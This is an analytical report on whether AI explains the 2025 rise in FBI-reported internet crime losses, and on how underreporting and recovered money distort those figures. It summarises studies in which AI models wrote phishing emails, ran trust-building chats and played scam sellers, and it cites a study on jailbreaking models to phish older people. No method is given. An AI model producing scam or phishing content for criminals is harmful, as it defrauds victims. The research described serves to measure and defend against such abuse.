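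Haywood Talcove, an executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told The Washington Times (2025) that roughly one in three major digital scams involved AI, up from a single-digit percentage a year earlier. His company helps federal agencies fight fraud, and the newspaper didn't explain how he arrived at the estimate.

If Talcove's shares applied to IC3's losses, scams involving AI would have taken about $7 billion in 2025 and at most $1.5 billion in 2024. That increase of at least $5.5 billion is larger than the whole rise in reported losses, so losses from scams without AI would have fallen by more than $1 billion. This suggests that scammers were adding AI to scams they already ran, in which case victims would have lost much of the $7 billion anyway.

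Still, a fairly small hidden effect would matter. If scammers used AI in cases that accounted for half of all 2025 losses, and it let them take 25% more than they otherwise would have, AI would have added $2.1 billion to the year's total, about half the size of the rise.

But all of that $2.1 billion counts toward growth only if AI added nothing to losses in 2024. If AI had raised losses by the same proportion that year, it would have added about $1.7 billion in 2024 and would account for only $0.4 billion of the increase.

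### Growth before ChatGPT

Reported losses grew faster before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, than they did afterward. They rose 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, an average of 57% a year, compared with an average of 27% a year from 2022 to 2025.

Custer's comparison starts in 2022, so it leaves out the faster growth in the years just before. Voice cloning and weaker text generators existed then, but probably few scammers relied on them. Investment fraud and cryptocurrency account for much of the growth in those years. A 25% increase in 2025 is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a new cause.

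Fraud losses might have grown more slowly without AI, since high growth rates are hard to sustain as the total gets larger. In dollars, the rise was bigger after ChatGPT, at about $3.5 billion a year compared with $3 billion before. If losses would have grown by only 15% in 2025 without AI, AI added $1.7 billion, or about 41% of the rise, but if they would have grown by 25%, it added nothing. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so comparing growth before and after ChatGPT can't settle how much AI contributed. The comparison does remove one argument for a large AI effect, that growth this fast must have a new cause.

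A better test is whether losses grew most in the crimes where AI should help most. Cryptocurrency investment fraud is probably one of them, because it takes weeks of chatting with victims. Its losses rose 25% in 2025, about the same as losses overall. Losses from other investment fraud and from government impersonation grew more than three times as fast.

The AI explanation fits 2024 better. Losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency rose by about two-thirds that year, while other losses barely grew. Chatbots also became the main writing tool in Southeast Asia's scam compounds that year, according to interviews in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). However, Bitcoin's price more than doubled in 2024, which would have made fake cryptocurrency investments easier to sell even without chatbots.

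### Trials of AI-written phishing

Experiments can compare the same kind of scam with and without AI, which isn't possible with IC3's data. Most of these experiments are about phishing emails.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know the researchers would track their clicks.

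| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with some human editing | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, these figures are rough. A result of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The gap between ordinary spam and the other three kinds of email is too large to be chance, but the trial was too small to rank those three.

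How much AI helps a phisher depends on the phisher's skill. A clumsy spammer who switched to AI might raise their click rate from 12% to 54%, while a skilled criminal would get no more clicks and would mainly save time. Using an economic model rather than data on observed crime, Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, because a person can't research thousands of targets one by one.

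An earlier field comparison, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), also found that AI-written phishing emails worked about as well overall as human-written ones, though the results varied by topic. The emails seemed to come from inside a large organization. Of 684 people who got an AI-written email, 13% clicked the link and 5% entered data.

AI-written phishing emails can seem more trustworthy than harmless ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked 70 people recruited online to rate emails, without telling them that the study was about AI. One group rated real phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones. Another group rated AI-written phishing emails, which were based on the supposed recipient's social media posts, 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless ones. The real phishing emails came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an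 industry body that collects reports of such emails. Someone had presumably already spotted them, so the comparison may overstate AI's advantage.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test in which 108 older volunteers received AI-written phishing emails and 12 clicked. The test included no human-written emails for comparison.

These results are hard to translate into national losses, because people who click don't necessarily lose money, and phishing complaints account for only 1% of the money reported to IC3. Phishing losses did triple in 2025, from $70 million to $216 million, while the number of complaints fell slightly. More convincing emails could explain that, but so could a few large thefts. The increase made up only 3% of the total rise in reported losses. The trials are more relevant to business email compromise, but its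 losses grew by only 10%.

### AI in long conversations

Investment fraud added far more to the 2025 total than phishing did. Gressel and colleagues studied investment fraud that starts with a fake relationship, both inside scam compounds and in an experiment.

Researchers interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them trafficked workers. In one company division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and building trust with them. Nearly all of that work consists of text messages, which a chatbot could in principle write.

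From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. This is the strongest evidence that scammers use AI far more than victims notice. It is also hard to reconcile with Talcove's estimate that AI was involved in fewer than one in ten scams in 2024. The researchers found people through aid groups, survivor networks and existing contacts, not by random sampling, so the result can't be generalized to every compound, but it is unlikely that all 34 were exceptions.

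If scam compounds were already using ChatGPT routinely in late 2024, AI contributed to that year's losses too. It could have added to the rise in losses in 2025 only if more compounds adopted it, workers used it for more tasks, or the models improved. All three probably happened to some extent, but the interviews don't show how much.

Insiders also said that trafficked labor was still cheaper than a fully automated system. None described a compound where AI ran the whole trust-building stage, and senior staff always took over when it was time to get the money. AI could bring more victims to that point, but a compound with too few senior staff might not be able to handle them all.

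In the experiment, 22 people each chatted with two partners over WhatsApp for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was an AI system. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

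That is a large difference, but it is based on six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle app for the human, so some participants may have found one more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced scammers might do better. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also very different from sending someone your savings.

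The trial makes it plausible that AI can build trust at least as well as a briefly trained person. It can't show that victims lose more than twice as much money to AI as to human scammers, so multiplying IC3's losses by the ratio of 46 to 18 would be a mistake.

Cost may not remain a barrier to AI-run scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Megan Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, asked ten AI models to play a seller who charges a delivery fee for a free item that never arrives. AI models also played the buyers. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and running the models for both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. One model refused every time, and buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity mostly kept their money.

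The 61% can't be used to estimate how often people would fall for the scam. No real person lost anything, and an AI buyer may be much easier to fool than a human one. The typical successful conversation also took three turns, while an investment scam can take months. Squire does show that short scam conversations had become almost free to run by November 2026, which matters more for the losses IC3 will report for 2026 and later than for those of 2025.

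### Scams that paid AI vendors

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions, compared real scam operations with and without links to AI vendors that were visible on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency payments. Those with links took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Chainalysis suggests that the operations linked to AI vendors are more efficient and may reach more victims.

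The ratio of 4.5 to 1 probably overstates how much AI increases scammers' income. A compound with 200 workers is more likely to buy AI software than a gang of five, and it would take in more money even without the software.

Hidden AI use may also make the gap look smaller than it is, because the group without links probably includes many scams that used AI. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and a subscription paid for by card leaves no trace on a blockchain. The first problem seems more serious because criminal operations vary so much in size, but how the two balance out can't be determined from Chainalysis's averages.

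The averages also don't show each group's share of total losses, which depends on how many operations each group had. Chainalysis's figures cover cryptocurrency scams worldwide, while IC3's cover reported losses of every kind, mostly in the US.

Even the growth in cryptocurrency scams is uncertain. According to ForkLog, Chainalysis put the 2025 total at $14 billion in January 2026 and expected it to pass $17 billion as it identified more scam accounts. Chainalysis had earlier raised its 2024 total from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. The $14 billion figure is 17% higher than the revised 2024 total and 41% higher than the initial estimate. Cryptocurrency losses reported to IC3 grew 22%.

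ForkLog also reports, from Chainalysis, that the average victim's loss rose 253%, from $782 to $2,764. IC3's average loss for complaints that mention cryptocurrency rose by only about 1%, to $62,604. Chainalysis's much smaller amounts may be averages per payment, in which case victims could have been sending the same money in fewer, larger transfers. IC3's complaints don't support the conclusion that AI has made scams far more damaging, which a reader might draw from the 253% alone.

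### Other reasons losses may have grown

If victims had become more willing to file complaints in 2025, the number of complaints would have risen and the average loss would have stayed about the same. Complaints naming a US state followed this pattern, rising 32% while the average loss stayed near $20,000. But the same pattern would appear if AI had helped scammers reach more people.

A better clue is that complaints also rose for crimes that have little to do with AI or fraud. Complaints about threats of violence more than tripled in 2025, and those about harassment and stalking rose 85%. Only 2% of the threat complaints and 4% of the harassment complaints mentioned AI. Part of the increase may come from complaints about crimes against children, which no longer had their own category in 2025. But even if all 7,239 of them were counted in these two categories, they would account for only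 about half of the combined increase.

Complaints rose for 22 of the 25 crime types that IC3 counted in both years. A rise across so many unrelated crimes suggests that people were more likely to report to IC3, but it's also possible that several kinds of crime grew at once. Threats and harassment also add almost nothing to losses.

The FBI's calls to victims are a less likely reason. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI has notified more than 8,000 people since January 2024, but only 3,780 in 2025, so the calls probably didn't lead more victims to file complaints in 2025 than in 2024.

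**Larger scam compounds.** More workers can hold more conversations with victims, with or without AI. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, but did not publish yearly counts that would show whether compounds expanded in 2025. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the compounds' main business, accounted for about a third of the rise in losses. That share is a rough guide to how much the compounds could have contributed, because independent scammers took some of that money and compounds also run other scams.

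**Cryptocurrency** lets victims send large sums abroad in transfers that are hard to reverse, and it probably explains much of the growth in losses in 2021 and 2022. It is a less convincing explanation for 2025, when losses grew faster in complaints that didn't mention cryptocurrency than in those that did. Losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency kiosks rose 58% to $389 million, but that increase of about $143 million was only 3% of the rise in total losses.

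Government impersonation accounted for 9% of the rise in losses, and it doesn't require AI. Ronald Miller, an FBI special agent, says in FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* that call centers use impersonation on older people because most of that generation respect law enforcement.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chainalysis found much faster growth, of 1,400%, in impersonation scams of all kinds. Chainalysis says scammers took $1 billion over three years through one of these, fake road-toll texts, but IC3 recorded only $129,624 in losses from toll scams in 2024. People may have reported the texts to IC3 without having paid, or reported stolen card details later as a different crime. With a gap that large, neither source reliably measures how fast impersonation grew.

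These explanations also overlap with AI. The FBI warned in July 2026 that criminals posing as its staff were using AI-generated videos to target people who had already lost money to scams. The U.S. Treasury's holiday advice in late 2025 named both AI and cryptocurrency as tools that make scams more convincing and easier to run on a large scale. If a trafficked worker in a Cambodian scam compound uses ChatGPT to persuade someone in Ohio to buy Bitcoin, the compound, the chatbot and the cryptocurrency may all have been necessary, and no formula would divide the loss fairly among them.

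AI probably added to the rise in 2025 but is unlikely to account for most of it. Scam compounds were already using AI in 2024, the scam best suited to chatbots grew no faster than fraud in general, and complaints also rose for crimes where AI plays little part. This evidence is indirect, and the judgment could be wrong if scammers began using AI much more heavily during 2025.

### Data that could separate the explanations

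IC3 could search its complaints from 2023 and 2024 for references to AI, to compare with the 2025 count. Analysts could also read a random sample of a few hundred AI-related complaints and record whether AI was the scammer's tool, a fake product or a passing mention. Neither step would detect AI use that victims didn't notice.

If the share of victims who file complaints rose from 10% to 12%, complaints would increase by a fifth with no change in crime. A regular national survey could detect such a change by asking people whether they had lost money to a scam and whether they had reported it to IC3.

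The best evidence of AI's effect on each scam is probably on seized devices, such as the phones and hard drives from the Shunda compound. If the chat logs are complete enough, researchers could compare how much money each worker took from victims per month before and after starting to use a chatbot. They would also need data on workers who never used one, for comparison, because the amounts can change for other reasons, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin.

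Chainalysis could do something similar by following the same operations over time. If scams that began paying an AI vendor in mid-2025 then grew faster than scams that were initially the same size but didn't pay one, that would be stronger evidence that AI caused the growth than the current comparison provides. When AI companies close a criminal group's accounts, they could also tell investigators the date, so that investigators could check whether the group's income fell afterwards.

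## Unreported losses and recovered money

The $20.877 billion in reported losses for 2025 is almost certainly far below what internet crime cost, because it leaves out everyone who never filed a complaint. It can also overstate some losses, because victims can count fake profits as losses, two complaints can describe the same money, and some people get money back after they file.

### How many victims report

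After FBI agents infiltrated the ransomware group Hive, they found that only about 20% of its victims had reported to law enforcement, according to the FBI's report for 2023. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the group's own systems and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But it covers one gang that attacked organizations, so it is a weak guide to how often people report losing money to fake shops or romance scams.

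To measure ordinary fraud, researchers have to survey the public. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports on a government survey of about 51,200 adults. The survey covered seven kinds of fraud over the previous 12 months and counted only cases in which the victim lost money. It estimated that about 3 million adults, or 1.25%, were victims. About 14% of them told the police.

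Reporting a crime to the police is not the same as filing a complaint with IC3. Morgan found that 10.2% of victims told a federal agency, a category that includes IC3, the FTC, the tax authorities and several others. The share who told IC3 can't have been higher than that and was probably much lower.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, collects reporting rates from sources including the Pew Research Center, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and a crime survey in England and Wales. The FTC prefers a lower rate from the economist Keith Anderson.

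| Whose reporting | Reported to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who lost money to an online scam or attack (Pew, 2025) | Law enforcement | 26% |
| Hive's ransomware victims | Law enforcement | about 20% |
| Fraud incidents in England and Wales | Police or the national fraud hotline | about 15% |
| US fraud victims, 2017 | Police | 14% |
| Internet crime victims (estimate by IC3's chief, 2018) | IC3 | 10–12% |
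| US scam victims (Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025) | Law enforcement | about 10% |
| US victims of mass-market fraud (Anderson) | Better Business Bureau or government | 4.8% |

These rates all show that most victims never contact the authorities, though many tell someone else. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey, 82% said they had told a payment provider. The rates don't show whether reporting has risen or fallen, because each source defined victims and authorities differently.

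### Why one rate doesn't fit every crime

Reporting varies widely by type of fraud. Morgan found that 37% of people deceived by a supposed lover, friend or relative told the police, compared with 10% of those who paid for a scam product or service.

Reporting also varies with the amount lost. Victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, and those who didn't had lost $700. The 14% of victims who told the police therefore accounted for about 45% of the money lost ($1.46 billion of $3.25 billion, calculated from Morgan's totals).

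The share of victims who report a crime can be much smaller than the share of losses reported. If nine people each lose $500 and don't file a complaint, while a tenth loses $20,000 and does, then 10% of the victims have reported 82% of the money lost.

The survey is weakest on the crimes that contribute most to IC3's total. About two-thirds of the victims had fallen for product or service scams, and the average loss was $1,090. Investment fraud, the costliest crime in IC3's data, was so rare in the sample that Morgan couldn't publish a reporting rate for it. The survey also left out businesses, so it doesn't cover business email compromise. A company that has just wired $500,000 to a thief has a good reason to report at once, because the FBI may be able to freeze the money, while one that has paid a ransom may prefer to keep quiet.

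### How the $148 billion estimate works

The Consumer Federation of America divides IC3's losses by a reporting rate:

estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share reported

In March 2026, the Consumer Federation of America divided the $16.6 billion in losses reported for 2024 by the survey's 14% and got $119 billion. In a July update, it multiplied the reported losses for 2025 by 7.1 (1 divided by 14%, rounded) and got $148.2 billion. The same multiplier gave $80.7 billion for complaints that mention cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion for those that mention AI.

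The result depends almost entirely on the rate. The figures below are calculated from IC3's 2025 totals. The 14% row differs slightly from the published estimates because it uses a multiplier of 7.14 (1 ÷ 0.14) instead of 7.1.

| Assumed share of losses reported | All losses | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $209 billion | $114 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 14% | $149 billion | $81 billion | $6.4 billion |
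| 30% | $70 billion | $38 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 45% | $46 billion | $25 billion | $2.0 billion |

The last row uses the share of lost money, rather than of victims, reported to police in the 2017 survey. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people with large losses may be more likely to report. It kept the 14% figure because, it says, no established national estimate reliably measures the difference. But Morgan's tables, the source of that figure, allow a rough estimate, and using it cuts the result by more than two-thirds.

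The Consumer Federation calls its estimate a "floor", but a defensible reading of its own source gives a much lower number, $46 billion. That number may be too low, because the 45% behind it describes reports to the police, and IC3 probably hears about a smaller share.

The dollar totals also give reason to doubt that the survey matches IC3's data. The survey put all personal fraud losses at $3.25 billion. IC3 recorded $3.5 billion in 2019, and multiplying that by 7.1 gives about $25 billion, nearly eight times the survey's total from two years earlier. Part of the gap comes from business losses, and part from very large losses that the statisticians capped to protect respondents' privacy. Still, a multiplier drawn from a survey of mostly small losses is unreliable for estimating a total made up mostly of large ones.

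The estimate also changes if reporting rates differ by crime. If victims reported 40% of the money lost to investment fraud and BEC, and 14% of everything else, the 2025 total would be about $95 billion. Both the 40% rate and the assumption that every crime has the same rate are invented.

A survey can also ask people directly how much they lost, which avoids the need for a reporting rate. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey put US scam losses at $64.8 billion. The Consumer Federation's comparable estimate, for scams alone in 2024, was $97.9 billion. The federation attributes the difference to the alliance's cap on extreme losses.

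The cryptocurrency and AI estimates are both parts of the $148.2 billion and overlap each other, so adding them together would count some losses twice. Multiplying the reported AI losses by 7.1 is meant to correct for victims who never filed a complaint, but it can't correct for those who filed without noticing that AI was involved. It also multiplies the losses from complaints that mention AI only in passing.

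The $148.2 billion also includes about $11 billion scaled up from complaints filed abroad. The Consumer Federation of America separately scales up the losses that IC3 assigns to US states, which gives $134 billion, or $1,009 per household. Under the Federation's own method, that is the better figure for the United States.

### The FTC's $15.9 billion

The FTC collects fraud reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. Consumers submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's congressional testimony *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

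The FTC's database collects reports made directly to the agency as well as reports from nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, the Postal Inspection Service, money transfer companies and IC3. A complaint to IC3 about a fake investment site could therefore count toward both the IC3 and FTC totals, even if the victim never contacted the FTC.

The FTC counts consumer fraud, including offline scams, while IC3's total also includes businesses' losses and attacks on computers. In the FTC's data, scammers received the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, whereas complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for more than half of IC3's losses.

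Adding the IC3 and FTC totals gives $36.8 billion but counts some losses twice. Without duplicates, the combined figure must lie between $20.9 billion, if IC3's total included all of the FTC's losses, and $36.8 billion, if the two totals had no losses in common. Neither extreme is realistic. The FTC's total can't contain everything IC3 counts as fraud, because IC3's fraud losses alone were $17.7 billion, more than the FTC's entire total.

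The FTC's totals also change after publication. AARP's comparison uses an FTC figure of $12.5 billion for 2024, but FTC (2025), a report on older consumers, gives about $12.8 billion. These different baselines probably explain why some accounts say losses reported to the FTC rose 25% in 2025 and others say 28%.

No agency is responsible for reconciling these counts. *Consumer Protection* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that at least 13 federal agencies work to counter scams, each largely on its own.

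### Where $196 billion and $500 billion come from

The FTC told Congress that, counting unreported losses, fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 15 times what they reported. That figure is the top of the FTC's range, though many accounts repeat it as a single estimate.

*Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, on fraud.org, links the FTC's figure to reporting rates of 2% to 6.7%. Dividing $12.5 billion by 6.7% gives $187 billion, and by 2% gives $625 billion. The FTC's figure would fit if the higher rate applied to nearly all the money and the lower rate to a small remainder, presumably from minor losses. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, not the FTC's description of its method.

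The FTC's range for older adults shows how uncertain such adjustments are. People aged 60 and over reported losing almost $2.4 billion in 2024, excluding IC3's data. The FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, which would mean they reported between about 3% and 24% of the money they lost. The FTC attributes the uncertainty to limited knowledge of underreporting, especially for high losses, which make up most of the total.

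The $500 billion figure has weaker support. The headline of *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a Fortune story by the Associated Press and the television program FRONTLINE, says that estimates reach "upwards of $500 billion annually" but doesn't name a source. The story itself describes the size of the problem using the FTC's estimate of close to $200 billion for 2024.

If losses were $500 billion, the FTC's 2025 total would mean that victims reported only about 3% of them. That would also average almost $3,800 per US household that year. Losses that high are possible, but an estimate this large needs a published method.

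### How reporting can create or hide a trend

Reported losses are actual losses multiplied by the share that victims report. IC3 sees only the reported total, so a change in it could come from a change in actual losses, in reporting, or in both. The three hypothetical cases below all produce roughly the totals that IC3 published for 2024 and 2025.

| What happened | Actual losses | Share reported | Reported losses |
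|---|---|---|---|
| Crime flat, more reporting | $150 billion → $150 billion | 11.1% → 13.9% | $16.7 billion → $20.9 billion |
| Crime up 25%, same reporting | $120 billion → $150 billion | 13.9% → 13.9% | $16.7 billion → $20.9 billion |
| Crime up 50%, less reporting | $100 billion → $150 billion | 16.7% → 13.9% | $16.7 billion → $20.9 billion |

In the first case, a shift of less than three percentage points accounts for the whole increase. A survey with a margin of error of two or three points could easily miss that shift.

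A falling reporting rate can also completely hide growth in actual losses. If actual losses rose from $100 billion to $125 billion while the share reported fell from 15% to 12%, reported losses would be $15 billion in both years.

The Consumer Federation calculates its estimates from IC3's totals using the same 2017 rate for every year, so the estimates rise by the same percentage as the totals. Their growth from $119 billion to $148 billion is therefore not separate evidence that scams got worse.

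Large losses make up most of the total, so it can change noticeably if relatively few more victims report. By the rough estimate given earlier, cryptocurrency complainants who lost more than $100,000 lost an average of about $436,000 each. If another 1,000 people like them had filed in 2025, they would have added about $436 million to reported losses, a tenth of the year's increase.

The mix of people who report fraud can change from year to year. In 2024, the FTC received about as many fraud reports as in 2023, but the share that included a loss rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose 25%. This means the number of reports with a loss rose by about 40%, while the average loss among them fell by about a tenth. Scammers may have succeeded more often, or fewer of the people who lost nothing may have reported it while more of those who lost money did.

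### Money frozen in bank accounts

IC3's Recovery Asset Team tries to stop stolen money before criminals can move it out of reach. The process, which the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, starts when a victim files a complaint with details of a transfer. The team then asks the bank that received the money to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can ask the bank holding that account to freeze it too. For transfers abroad, the team works with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FBI offices overseas and foreign police.

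In August 2025, for example, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers filed with IC3, the team contacted the bank, which replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

The team started this process 3,900 times in 2025, in cases involving $1.164 billion in attempted theft. Banks froze $679 million of that, or 58%, which the FBI calls the "success rate".

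The 58% applies only to those 3,900 incidents, which equal about 0.4% of the year's complaints and averaged roughly $298,000 each. In each, somebody reported a transfer that a bank might still be able to stop. A victim who sent cryptocurrency over four months, as Ruth did in the invented case, has a much lower chance of getting it frozen. The $679 million frozen is 3% of all reported losses.

Older people benefited less. Of the 3,900 incidents, 642 involved victims aged 60 or over, and banks froze 50% of the money at stake, $33 million of $65 million. This age group reported losing $7.75 billion in all. Only 64 of their incidents involved investment fraud, the crime that cost them the most. The process works through banks, and much of the older victims' money had probably left the banking system before they realized they had a problem.

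Freezing an account stops money from leaving it but doesn't settle who owns the money. In the Missouri case described earlier, the frozen account had also received wires from other victims, so someone had to determine which money belonged to whom. The FBI links the related $6 million theft from a city government in Oregon to a lawsuit in which federal prosecutors sought to recover $6.7 million. The FTC, which refers some of its reports to the team, describes wires of $49,500, $50,000 and $75,000 that banks froze in full "for possible recovery".

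The FBI publishes how much money banks froze but not how much victims got back. It also doesn't say whether it subtracts returned money from reported losses, and the two corrections it describes, for foreign currency and duplicates, wouldn't do that. If victims got back all the frozen money and the FBI subtracted none of it, the year's net losses would be about $20.2 billion instead of $20.9 billion.

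Other evidence suggests that few scam victims recover anything. Reporters from the Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 people who had lost money to online scams, according to Fortune. Only one had recovered any of it, through a settlement with her bank. The reporters didn't choose these people at random, and someone whose bank quickly reversed a wire would be less likely to be interviewed, so the true share of victims who recover money is probably higher.

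The FTC says it obtained more than $1.8 billion in redress for consumers in fiscal year 2025. That sum covers deceptive and unfair business practices in general, including cases against established companies, so it doesn't measure how much scam victims recovered.

### What Operation Level Up saved

In Operation Level Up, FBI agents use IC3 complaints to find victims of cryptocurrency investment scams and warn them. The FBI estimates that the operation saved victims $225.9 million in 2025 and more than $500 million since January 2024.

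The FBI has to estimate this amount because it is money that victims didn't send. Its annual report doesn't give a formula, but the examples suggest that the estimate relies on what victims were about to do. One was going to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account, another was selling her house to invest $500,000, and a third was getting a loan to send $400,000.

The FBI notified 3,780 people in 2025, so the average saving comes to about $60,000 per person. Some of them would have stopped sending money anyway. The FBI says 22% already knew about the scam, and a bank might have refused a transfer or a relative might have stepped in. Others would have sent more than they were planning to at the time of the agent's call. Comparing notified victims with similar people whom agents couldn't reach would give a better estimate, if the FBI could follow both groups.

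The program seems worthwhile even if the estimate is too high by half. Agents also referred 38 people for suicide intervention in 2025.

The $226 million shouldn't be subtracted from the $20.877 billion, since victims never lost it. Adding it to the $679 million in frozen funds could also count some money twice, because the FBI's results for Level Up include several bank transfers that the Recovery Asset Team's process reversed.

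### Losses that come after the scam

Criminals know that victims want their money back. Fortune describes a widower, Simon, who lost $800,000 to a fictitious woman he met online. After he tried to report the loss to the local police and the FBI, another scammer offered to put him in touch with the Secret Service to recover the money, for a fee.

The $1.4 billion in recovery scam complaints may include losses from earlier scams. If all of that money also appeared in earlier complaints and IC3 caught none of the duplicates, the national total would be about 7% too high. The real error must be smaller, because victims paid some of the money in new fees, and some never reported the first scam, so the recovery complaint is the only record of it.

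Simon also had costs that IC3's total isn't designed to include. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in taxes on the retirement savings he had withdrawn and lost.
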